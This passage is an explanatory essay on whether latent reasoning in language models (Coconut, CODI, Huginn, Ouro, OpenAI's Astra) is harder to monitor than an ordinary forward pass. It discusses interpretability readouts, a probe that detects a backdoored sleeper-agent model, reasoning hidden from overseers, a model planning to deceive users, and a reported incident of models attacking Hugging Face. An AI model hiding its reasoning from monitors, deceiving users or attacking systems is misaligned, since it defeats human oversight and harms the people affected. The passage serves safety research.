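# The argument that latent reasoning is no more alien than an ordinary deep forward pass

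## Forward passes, text reasoning and two kinds of latent reasoning

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model carries from one step to the next in vectors of numbers instead of written words. Researchers also call it neuralese. The more familiar alternative is the text chain of thought, the readable reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Since 2024, several groups have built models that do some or all of their reasoning latently. In *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, Arike (2025) called readable chains of thought perhaps the most powerful tool available for understanding language models, and reviewed the new designs because losing them seemed concerning.

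One argument is that these designs should worry interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, no more than ordinary models do. An ordinary model already passes vectors through dozens of layers before it produces a single word. On this view, feeding the vectors back in only lengthens that computation, so latent reasoning is no more alien than a deep forward pass. The strength of the argument depends a lot on what a given design feeds back and where.

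### One token through a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of learned numbers. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the position holding "is" can receive what earlier layers computed at "France". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

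Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector that was already there. Writing h(ℓ) for the vector after layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The value of the residual stream at a given layer and position is a hidden state, which has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

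After the last layer, an output map turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, say "Paris", appends it to the text and runs the model again. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in a prediction of the next token.

### What a written token drops and what the cache keeps

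A text chain of thought needs no change to the model's architecture. The model writes a step, which becomes part of the input to later forward passes. Writing out the steps can greatly improve accuracy. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), the small model GPT-2, trained on grade-school mathematics problems, solved 16.5% of the test problems when it had to answer at once and 42.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

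Each written token can carry only a little information, though. Huginn, a latent-reasoning model described below, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 16 bits. Doubling the vocabulary would raise the limit to only 17 bits. Huginn's hidden state has 5,280 numbers, which take up about 84,000 bits at 16 bits each. That figure measures storage and surely overstates how much the model uses, but the gap is still very large.

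After the model samples a token, later forward passes can still use other information from the hidden state. At every layer, attention computes two vectors from each position's hidden state: a key, which helps determine whether the position is relevant to a later one, and a value, which holds the information to copy if it is. The software stores both in a cache, where later forward passes look them up. In the discussion under Arike's review, one commenter claimed that a model has to recalculate its whole understanding of the context for each token, but withdrew the claim when another pointed out the cache. A third, nostalgebraist, argued that the cache lets a transformer "write out a haystack and then find the needle in it", which might not be possible with a single fixed-size hidden state.

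The cache does not let information from higher layers reach lower ones. If layer 30 computes a result at one position, later positions can use it from layer 31 upwards, but not in layers 1 to 30. Arike describes this geometrically, saying that information in self-attention moves vertically and diagonally, never horizontally. The sampled token is the only route from the top of the stack to the bottom, so no chain of computation between one written token and the next can have more steps than the model has layers.

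### Feeding the hidden state back: Coconut and CODI

Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, widens that route. The model reads a question, and a special marker switches it into latent mode. It still runs an ordinary forward pass, but instead of applying the output map and choosing a token, the software takes the last layer's hidden state at the final position, after the final normalisation, and uses it as the input embedding at the next position. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought. Another forward pass turns it into the next one, and after a set number of passes a second marker switches the model back to writing words. The cache works as before, so each pass can also attend to the question and the earlier thoughts.

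GPT-2 had been trained to take token embeddings as input, so it needed further training to use a vector from its final layer instead. Hao and colleagues started with worked solutions in text. In the first stage of training, they replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts. In the next stage they replaced the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remained. The training loss covered only the text after the thoughts, so the thoughts had to help the model predict that text but did not have to encode the steps they replaced.

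The results are now mostly of historical interest. With six continuous thoughts, Coconut scored 34.1% on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, against 42.9% for text reasoning. It used 8.2 tokens and thoughts per problem, compared with 25.0 for text reasoning. The control experiments are more informative. With the same curriculum but a fixed "pause" token in place of each thought, the score was 24.1%, so feeding back the vector added about ten points on this task. On the logic puzzle ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0% against 77.5% for text reasoning, but the version with pause tokens reached 96.6%, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of feeding back hidden states. Without the curriculum, Coconut did no better on mathematics than a model that answered immediately.

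*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the feedback step but changes the training. It uses a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another, but here the same network is both teacher and student. As teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer, and as student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at every layer, but only at the token just before the answer, typically the colon in "The answer is:". CODI also passes each thought through a small two-layer network before feeding it back, so the model receives a learned transformation of the hidden state rather than the state itself.

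This nearly closed the gap on GPT-2, with 43.7% on GSM8K against 44.1% for text reasoning. The gap was wider on a Llama model with a billion parameters (the learned numbers that define a network), at 55.6% against 61.6%.

### Repeating layers: Huginn and Ouro

The other family of designs leaves the sequence of tokens alone and adds computation inside each forward pass. A looped model, or recurrent-depth model, applies the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. It still writes text, and may well write a chain of thought.

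Huginn, from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two opening layers encode the input into a vector e at each position. A core of four layers then runs r times, starting from a state s(0) made of random numbers:

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

Here R is the four-layer core. Two closing layers convert the final state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the computation runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

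Huginn receives the encoded input, e, again at every loop, which is called input injection. It concatenates e with the state and maps the result back to the normal size, though in smaller models adding e to the state works equally well. Geiping and colleagues compare the process to gradient descent, which also needs the data at every step. Together with the random starting state, input injection encourages the state to settle in the same place wherever it began. During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random, around a mean of 32, and computed the loss only on the final prediction.

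Ouro, the model from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), repeats its entire stack of layers four times, with no separate opening or closing layers. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. Each loop starts from the hidden state at the end of the previous one, and Ouro does not re-inject the input. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) distinguishes looped models that re-inject the input, like Huginn, from those that only carry the state forward, like Ouro.

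Ouro's training differs too. Zhu and colleagues apply the output map after every loop and train all four predictions. A small component called an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop at each loop, and these probabilities weight the four losses. Another term keeps the weight from concentrating on the last loop. Ouro is therefore trained so that the output map can decode its hidden state after each loop, whereas Huginn's training doesn't require this for intermediate states. Comparisons of how readable the two models are need to account for this difference.

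A looped model can be about as deep as an ordinary one. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, define virtual depth as the number of layer applications in one forward pass, including repeats. The larger Ouro has a virtual depth of 192. Huginn at 16 loops has a virtual depth of 68, only slightly more than the 64 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. Repeating layers still makes some difference at equal depth. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, cite a comparison between a 12-layer block applied twice and 24 distinct layers. The looped model was better at mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) and somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

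The looped designs also differ from Coconut in how far a latent chain can run. Huginn starts each new token from a fresh random state, so what it computes in its loops reaches later tokens through attention or the text. Coconut's chain continues across positions with no token in between. The distinction is not strict, because Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn can also start a token from the previous token's final state without extra training. Arike considered this the most concerning part of their paper, but noted that the benchmarks seem to have been run without it.

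### Reading a hidden state

Most attempts to read hidden states assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, called a feature. The further a hidden state extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. For example, researchers have found a direction along which they can push a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this assumption as a useful approximation, not a law, because some concepts seem to take more complicated shapes. They also warn that a model may represent refusal elsewhere even when researchers have found one direction for it.

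A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Barez and colleagues describe one built for a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted trigger that behaves normally when the year is 2023 and dangerously when it is 2024. To build it, researchers recorded hidden states while the model processed the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and subtracted one average from the other. Scoring new prompts along the resulting direction separated triggered prompts from untriggered ones almost perfectly, at above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. A probe like this shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it.

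The logit lens applies the output map, normally used only on the last hidden state, to an earlier one. If it already ranks "Paris" first halfway up the stack on "The capital of France is", the answer was probably taking shape by that layer. The lens needs no training, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that earlier work found it untrustworthy in early layers and useless on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Later methods account for the layers between the hidden state and the output before applying the output map. The Jacobian lens, for example, approximates those layers by their average linear effect.

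Activation patching tests whether a hidden state plays the role that a readout suggests. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Japan is" and saves the hidden state at "Japan" in a middle layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of France is" and replaces the hidden state at "France" in the same layer with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Tokyo", the saved state carried the identity of the country and later layers used it. If the output is still "Paris", the result is less conclusive, because the model may also store the information somewhere else.

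### What "alien" means

In Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, the computer scientist Luke Zettlemoyer cautions that text holds models to patterns of reasoning that humans use, and that models that reason without words might work in ways that do not suit human thinking. People who worry about latent reasoning often have something like this in mind. The worry is hard to test as stated, so here we call a representation alien if no readout can match it to human concepts in a way that intervening on the model confirms.

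The second half of the definition guards against readouts that merely look convincing. Wang and Reid similarly accept a readout only if it picks out the relevant word well above chance and if editing the hidden state along the same direction changes the model's behaviour. The second condition rules out a probe that scores well on information no later layer uses.

One tool's failure to read a representation does not make that representation alien either. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens produced nothing readable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer, produced sensible predictions from the same hidden states.

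A concept can be alien and still orderly. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently in many contexts but that people have no word for, and these would count as alien. A very long computation through familiar features would not count as alien, even if nobody could follow it from end to end.

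## The case that latent reasoning is only a longer forward pass

People usually make this argument in pieces, in research papers, blog posts and, in September 2026, a public dispute over OpenAI's model Astra. In its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. An ordinary forward pass is already a chain of updates to vectors, and none of the steps between the input and the predicted token is in words.
2. Feeding a vector back into the model applies the same kinds of layers again. It adds no new kind of operation.
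3. The vector that comes back lives in the same residual stream and represents concepts with the same feature directions.
4. Tools that read hidden states between layers should therefore also work between loops or continuous thoughts, and the only difference left is length.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* (2026), which argues for a norm against latent recurrence, grants that models already communicate with themselves in neuralese between layers. *What is neuralese?* (2026) treats Astra's reported design as a step towards losing oversight, but also compares neuralese to the messages that intermediate layers pass forward. For looped models, there is a short proof that looping adds no new operation. The claim about shared feature directions is empirical, and the argument depends mostly on it.

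### Unrolling a looped model

Suppose a block has two layers, f₁ and f₂. Each is a function that takes the hidden states at all positions and returns updated ones. A model that runs the block three times on hidden states h computes

f₂(f₁(f₂(f₁(f₂(f₁(h))))))

An ordinary six-layer network can do the same computation as the looped model if layers 1, 3 and 5 have the weights of f₁ and layers 2, 4 and 6 have the weights of f₂. On any input, the two networks produce the same hidden states after every layer, and so the same output. A researcher who saw only the hidden states could not tell which network had produced them. The same construction works for any block of L layers looped R times, and gives an ordinary network with R × L layers whose weights repeat every L layers.

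Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, works through a real case, Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. The 23rd layer application uses the weights of layer 1, the 24th uses those of layer 2, and so on up to the 44th. Similar counts for other models show how deep latent reasoning currently goes:

| Model | Calculation | Layer applications |
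|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 × 2 | 44 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer | 64 × 1 | 64 |
| Huginn with 16 loops | 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 | 68 |
| GPT-2 with six continuous thoughts | 12 × 7 | about 84 |
| Huginn with 32 loops | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 | 132 |
| Ouro, larger version | 48 × 4 | 192 |

Ouro is three times as deep as Qwen3.6-27B, a real difference but not one that would require a new science of interpretability.

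The proof requires each layer application to keep its own attention keys and values. In a 44-layer network, layer 23 attends to states at earlier positions that have already gone through 22 layers. The looped version must do the same on its second pass, so it needs a second set of cache entries. Nanbeige has a second set, and when its developers tried sharing one set between the two passes, the cache halved but the model performed worse.

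The equivalence fails if Huginn's option to share cache entries between loops is turned on. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, gives the example of a model with ten loops and room for only five sets of entries. Loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, so the next token's loop 1 attends to what the previous token stored in loop 6. Information therefore passes from late in one token's computation to early in the next token's, which cannot happen in an ordinary stack. The chain of computation can then grow with every token, even if the tokens are filler. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

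Even without weight sharing, Huginn would differ slightly from a plain stack of transformer layers. It injects the input at every loop and rescales the residual stream after each update, whereas many transformers normalise only the copy that a layer reads. Geiping and colleagues found that they needed this rescaling to train the loop at scale. An unrolled Huginn would have to include both operations, which are simple but mean that its residual stream is not purely a sum of what the layers have added.

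### What the equivalence leaves open

Every looped model is equivalent to a deep network that repeats its weights, which most deep networks do not do. Arike (2026), in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, guesses that a looped model is slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth, because sharing weights limits what it can compute. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that looped models can learn some operations that standard models cannot learn from the same data.

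These positions are compatible. An ordinary network can compute anything a looped model can at the same depth, because its layers can always use copies of the looped model's weights, but training may not find those weights. Raschka describes experiments in which repeating layers improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged, so looping seems to affect what a model learns. The proof concerns a finished network, and two networks of equal depth may have learned quite different ways of solving a problem.

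Unrolling also doesn't show that the loops use the same feature directions. All layers in a transformer share a residual stream, but a direction that stands for "France" in layer 5 could mean something else in layer 37. Repeated weights give some reason to expect consistency, because an MLP unit that responds to a direction on the first loop will respond to it on every later loop. Two distinct layers have no such constraint. But the model could still learn to write later results along other directions, which other units in the same layer pick up. Only measurements on trained models can show how similar the loops are.

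Geiping and colleagues cite evidence that the middle layers of ordinary transformers are interchangeable, and that the first and last layers differ noticeably from them. This is partly why Huginn repeats only its middle layers. The evidence supports the argument more strongly for designs that loop middle layers than for designs that feed a vector from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Ouro feeds vectors back this way, although its layers learned to accept them during training. Coconut does the same with a model that originally learned to read only token embeddings.

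### Why Coconut is only approximately a deeper network

Hao and colleagues run one forward pass for each continuous thought and one more to produce the text that follows. With six thoughts, a 12-layer GPT-2 makes seven passes, so the longest chain of computation before the first word of the answer has about 84 layers. However, an ordinary 84-layer network would be wired differently.

In a looped model, every position in the text goes through every loop. Coconut processes the question only once, through 12 layers, and then adds a new position for each thought. The first layer of the seventh pass is the 73rd in the chain. In an ordinary network, layer 73 would attend to a question already processed by 72 layers, but in Coconut it attends to keys and values computed from the question's original embeddings. Earlier thoughts also stay in the cache, so a later pass can attend to each of them separately.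 The result looks more like a row of short stacks, each able to attend to the ones before it, than one tall stack.

The connection between passes is also unusual, because a last-layer vector goes straight into the first layer. The final normalisation keeps the vector from being too large, and in GPT-2 it somewhat resembles an ordinary input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so a final vector that strongly predicts "seven" also lines up with the embedding of "seven". But the vector can line up with several tokens at once and carry information that has little to do with any of them.

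Coconut's training gives another reason to doubt that feature directions are shared. Hao and colleagues say their objective leaves the model free to learn more effective representations of reasoning steps than human language offers. If the model does learn them, the fed-back vectors might use directions that ordinary passes do not. The unrolling argument can't rule this out, and it would be odd to assume that the method failed to achieve something its designers hoped for.

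When GPT-2 wrote out its mathematics, it used 25 tokens per problem, or about 300 layer applications, far more than Coconut's 84. Text reasoning differs from Coconut in producing a readable token after every 12 layers, not in being shorter. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step.

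### Lucassen's puzzle

James Lucassen made a version of the argument in a short online post comparing Coconut with Huginn. He found Coconut very scary because it makes the chain of thought illegible. An overseer could look up the token nearest to each continuous thought, but this would lose information because each thought is meant to hold more than one token can. Huginn seemed better to him because he thought its skip connections, which carry a vector forward alongside the updates to it, might keep the logit lens working. Huginn would allow more computation between readable tokens, but it seemed to him no more dangerous than an ordinary model of equivalent depth.

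He then suggested that Coconut was roughly the same as running Huginn's method for a single token. He reasoned that Coconut effectively has skip connections too, because it generates its thoughts one position at a time, like tokens. He also argued that the logit lens should still apply, because Coconut uses the same residual stream with the same feature directions. He asked why it seemed so much scarier, given these similarities.

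Lucassen offers this as a confusion he has run into, and does not conclude that Coconut is safe. He traces it to how he pictured a forward pass. Logit lens results had led him to think of the computation inside a pass as short-sighted and aimed at the next token, so he found it hard to imagine far-reaching plans there and easier to imagine them in the chain of thought. This view seemed strange once he had spelled it out, since a forward pass and a chain of thought differ only by an occasional step that converts a vector into a token and back. He took Coconut's success as evidence against the view.

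That evidence is fairly weak, since feeding vectors back clearly beat pause tokens on mathematics but not on ProsQA. Coconut is also less like Huginn than Lucassen's question suggests, because its passes connect so differently. His puzzle is still a good one, because someone persuaded that Coconut resembles an ordinary pass could become either calmer about Coconut or more worried about ordinary passes.

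### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, and several safety researchers reacted with alarm. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim pointed out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Pachocki and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design.

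Pachocki's reply relies on something close to this argument, since it focuses on total depth rather than on whether layers repeat. Arike reports that a commentator who posts as thebes made the argument directly, saying that monitoring a 32-layer model looped twice is not inherently harder than monitoring a 64-layer model run once. Arike agrees when the depths are equal, but is more concerned about looped models overall, because a developer could train one with few loops and later increase the number.

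*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes others who took a similar position. A commentator called xuan compared recurrent depth to stacking more layers, except that the number of layers can vary, and promised to reconsider if Astra turned out to run the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers but thought that a slide towards many loops would be very bad.

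Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* defends this view with the fewest qualifications. He writes that reusing layers adds computation in hidden states before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. A looped model may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger model. Of two earlier OpenAI models, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer.

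The comparison is a useful argument against the idea that looping is especially good at hiding reasoning, but it is less reassuring about monitoring in general. Raschka notes that OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for Astra, mostly in connection with shorter and less informative reasoning traces. If larger models also put less of their reasoning into text, they may be worrying too.

These defences concern looped models, mostly with modest numbers of loops, and do not automatically apply to Coconut. They also depend on facts that OpenAI has not published. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but says Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Baert adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra's cache works or whether its depth figure covers one token or a whole response. With cache sharing, the depth for one token could be very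 different from the depth for a whole response.

### Sameness of kind, readability and safety

Someone who accepts all the premises can conclude that a latent state is the same kind of thing as a hidden state inside an ordinary deep pass. This conclusion only compares the two, so researchers should expect to read the latent states of a looped pass about as well as they can read ordinary hidden states, however well or poorly that is.

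*Reflections on Neuralese* says latent reasoning takes place in the same latent space that a model uses within a single forward pass, but still treats it as a new "language" that researchers need to understand. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, goes further and counts any circuit computation in a model as neuralese. roon concludes that monitoring will have to depend on strong interpretability of model internals. That conclusion follows from the similarity only if such interpretability is achievable, which is a separate assumption.

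How interpretable looped models seem also depends on what they are compared with. In the discussion of Arike's post, one commenter considered them better for interpretability than standard models of equal depth, but worse than standard models with equally many parameters. Both could be true. On this argument, running Nanbeige's 22 layers twice makes it no more alien than a 44-layer model, but it still leaves more computation to interpret than running them once.

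The argument does not settle whether latent reasoning is safe, because a long computation could use familiar features throughout and still produce a plan that no overseer notices. People can also accept the argument but oppose latent reasoning for practical reasons. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* grants that a 128-layer model looped eight times is not inherently harder to monitor than one with 1,024 layers, but it favours a rule against latent recurrence over a limit on depth, because there is no agreed limit and outsiders do not know how many layers frontier models have.

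## Three replies to the argument

One answer to Lucassen's puzzle is to worry about ordinary forward passes too. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a post written within months of Coconut's release, takes this approach by treating continuous thoughts as part of an extended forward pass. It concludes that translating them faithfully is about as hard as translating any vector from any layer of a transformer. That problem is unsolved, and some researchers think attempts to solve it may be doomed.

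The post therefore accepts that latent reasoning resembles a deep pass, but not the assumption that tools can already read hidden states between layers.

Like Lucassen, the post notes that converting a continuous thought to a token loses information. It adds that token embeddings are sparse. GPT-2 has about 50,000 in a 768-dimensional space, which leaves a lot of room for useful vectors that correspond to no token. Both points are stronger objections to readouts that return a single token than to probes and activation patching, which don't need a concept to have its own token. A vector that matches no single word might still match a phrase.

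Training a translator is difficult because nobody has a collection of vectors paired with their meanings in English. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment that worked around this with a game. One agent knew which of two bird pictures had a star and had to tell another agent using only vectors. A classifier then learned to predict the starred picture from the message. The closest equivalent for a language model would translate a vector into the prompt that produced it. But such a translator could be accurate and still useless for catching deception, because a plan to write secure code faithfully and a plan to deceive the user while writing it would both translate to "Please write me secure code".

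Overseers already use text, though it is far from a perfect record. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face.

*Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* is more optimistic and expects existing interpretability techniques to carry over to continuous thoughts fairly easily. It still advises against building latent reasoning models, partly because fully explaining their thoughts in complex domains may become intractable. The two posts agree that latent and ordinary hidden states are similar, and differ mainly on how well people can interpret either.

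### Is feeding a vector back like adding a layer?

Other critics dispute the similarity itself. Their first objection is that Coconut feeds its vectors back into the model's first layer, which originally learned to read token embeddings. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) mentions that language models often have difficulty with continuous inputs that were not part of their original training. Shibo Hao, who led the work on Coconut, told Quanta Magazine that he suspects the model would have done better if it had learned latent reasoning from the start.

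In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) give a similar explanation for why Coconut needs its curriculum. Without it, they argue, the vectors the model generates do not match those that valid reasoning would produce. They point to ProntoQA, a test of simple logical proofs, where removing the curriculum cut Coconut's score from 99.8% to 52.4%, far below the 93.8% of a model that answered immediately.

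This objection is weaker for looped models. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes using the shared residual stream to turn an ordinary model into a looped one, by feeding a block of layers its own output as input. The model still needs more training to use the loop well, and Raschka says Nanbeige's developers got better results by training a looped model from scratch than by converting an existing one. The entry point is a good reason to check whether feature directions stay the same, but it doesn't show that they change.

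The number of steps also differs. An ordinary pass always ends at the last layer, whereas a loop can run for as long as someone lets it. In the discussion under *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Arike explains that developers might train with few loops and run more later because adding layers to an ordinary model makes pretraining slower and more expensive. A long run can then produce states that the repeated layers never processed in training.

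### Tokens as error correction

Suppose ten people each copy a three-centimetre line by eye from the person before them. Every copy is off by a millimetre or so, and the tenth line may be noticeably wrong although nobody made an obvious mistake. Now suppose each person instead measures the line, rounds to the nearest centimetre and draws a new line of that length. Any error below half a centimetre disappears at the next copy. A larger error can permanently change the length from 3 to 4 centimetres, but it is easy to find who made it.

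*The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* makes this point about language models with the example of analogue and digital telephone relays. Choosing a token works like the rounding in a digital relay. If the final hidden state is slightly off but the model still picks the same token, the next pass starts from a clean embedding. If it picks a wrong token, the mistake appears in the text, where the model can detect it and try something else. When a vector of 4,096 numbers is slightly off, nothing marks which part is the error, and Coconut passes the whole vector, including the error, to the next pass.

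The post's author argues that this holds even though the cache stores keys and values computed from unrounded hidden states, because errors in the cache only travel upwards through the layers. By the time the model chooses the next token, they have built up over no more than one forward pass.

Zou and colleagues give a mathematical version. They consider errors too small to change which token scores highest, and prove that a text chain with only such errors produces the same tokens as a clean one. This is true almost by definition. For a latent chain of M steps, they derive an expected squared error of

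dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

Here d is the number of dimensions, σ² is the variance of the new noise that each step adds in each dimension, and L is the factor by which a step stretches an existing error. With L at 1.1, the squared error after six steps is about 10 times that of a single step. After 100 steps it is about 900 million times as large, although normalisation would stop the growth in a real state long before that. With L at 0.9, the squared error levels off at about 5.3 times that of a single step. Zou and colleagues define L as the most that a step can stretch a difference, so the formula gives an upper limit on the squared error.

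So the mathematics alone doesn't show that errors will keep growing. That depends on whether a trained model's steps amplify or shrink small errors, which researchers have to measure. Zou and colleagues also blame compounding error for Coconut's poor results on mathematics, but this can't be the whole explanation, because CODI also feeds back unrounded vectors and came within half a point of text reasoning on GPT-2.

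A commenter on *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* asked why errors should build up over recurrent passes but not over one long forward pass. The author did not claim to know where the cut-off lies, but replied that long chains would be far worse than three latent passes, which might be mostly fine. Even a single pass, the author added, might benefit from some correction partway through. This seems to concede that the difference is length. The objection is then that length can damage the state itself, so a tool that can read the state at step 3 may fail at step 300.

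The danger for interpretability is a state that the model can still use but that readouts built on earlier steps misread. A state that moves so far that the model's own layers stop working is less of a concern, because the model will give wrong answers and few people will want to use it.

Error correction also doesn't require human words. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a recurrent model whose latent state includes discrete values. During training, its developers occasionally corrupted some of these values at random, so the model had to learn to detect and repair mistakes. *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* suggests shrinking the vocabulary to perhaps 500 tokens and making the model develop its own language, and concedes that this sounds like "AI Safety hell". Such a language could remove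 errors very well and still be unreadable.

Some designs write out only part of the reasoning. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) repeats the claim that small errors accumulate in fully latent chains, and describes VITAL, a method that mixes latent steps with written tokens. On grade-school mathematics, numbers made up a much larger share of VITAL's written output than of a full chain of thought. Other designs write every token but do not restart from the token alone. Raschka describes the full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, which combines each new token's embedding with the previous token's final hidden state, so errors too small to change the token can still carry over.

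### Training without written steps

The argument also assumes that latent states use the same feature directions as ordinary ones, and training could make this false even if no errors build up. Written reasoning inherits human concepts from text, and Zettlemoyer told Quanta Magazine he was wary of models that reason without words for this reason. If training rewards a latent chain only for its final answer, any vector that leads to the right answer is as good as any other. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* raises the same concern about all reasoning without a chain of thought.

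Coconut and CODI are poor tests of this because both learned from worked solutions in text. Hao and colleagues considered this training a limitation and would ideally have trained Coconut on questions and answers alone. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* treats it as an advantage, because learning from real human reasoning may bias a model against completely alien styles.

The main reply is that nobody trains the middle layers of an ordinary model on words either. Pretraining compares only the final prediction with the actual next token. That comparison doesn't require layer 30 of 60 to represent a country or a refusal along a direction that people can find, yet researchers do find such directions. In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper on patterns inside its Claude models that it calls the J-space. Bergmann (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future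 of AI* that the work also produced a new readout, the J-lens. If nameable concepts can form in the middle of a forward pass without direct training, they could form in the middle of a latent chain too.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because an ordinary middle layer is close to text on both sides. The input text enters a few dozen layers below it, and a few dozen layers above it, pretraining compares a prediction with the actual text at every token. A latent chain trained only on answers might run through hundreds of layers between the question and the first word that training checks.

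How far such a chain would move from human concepts is hard to predict. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that a useful model still has to write essays, emails and code, so thinking in concepts far from language would require extra work to translate them. On this view, the outcome depends on how close human abstractions already are to the best ones for intelligent thought. The amount of training also matters. The same post estimates that labs once used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for later training, but says the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply roughly equal amounts.

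Written reasoning can also move away from ordinary language when training rewards only correct answers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* distinguishes this from neuralese because the model still writes tokens. An overseer could at least see that the words had become strange.

Developers can also train a latent chain without final-answer rewards. *Neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* points out that continuous thoughts, unlike sampled tokens, let developers calculate how a small change at each step would affect the answer. They could therefore train a model to tell jokes by giving it examples of good jokes and adjusting the whole chain to make those jokes more likely. They would not need a separate scoring model, which the model being trained might learn to fool. But this method still checks only the joke, and one commenter objects that gradient training can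 make outputs look right on the training examples without guaranteeing anything about the process behind them.

### Drift during a run and change over training

People use "drift" both for errors that build up while a model runs and for concepts that shift as it trains. It is clearer to use the word only for the first, where the weights stay fixed and the state changes as the steps repeat. Concepts shift when training changes the weights, so that a direction comes to represent something else or the model learns a concept that people lack.

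A model could have either problem without the other. Its state might remain stable for 1,000 loops while representing concepts that nobody recognises, or it might represent only familiar concepts but become unstable by step 500.

The two problems also need different tests. To test for drift, researchers can run one finished model for more and more steps and check whether a readout keeps working. To test for change of meaning, they can take a readout from an early stage of training and apply it to later versions of the model, at the same step and on the same inputs. If the old readout fails, they should fit a new one before calling the representation alien, because a familiar concept may only have moved to another direction.

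### The questions of fact

Some of the alarm over Astra doesn't depend on any of this. Several experts told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about a precedent that other companies would follow and extend. The dispute over whether latent reasoning is alien turns on more specific questions:

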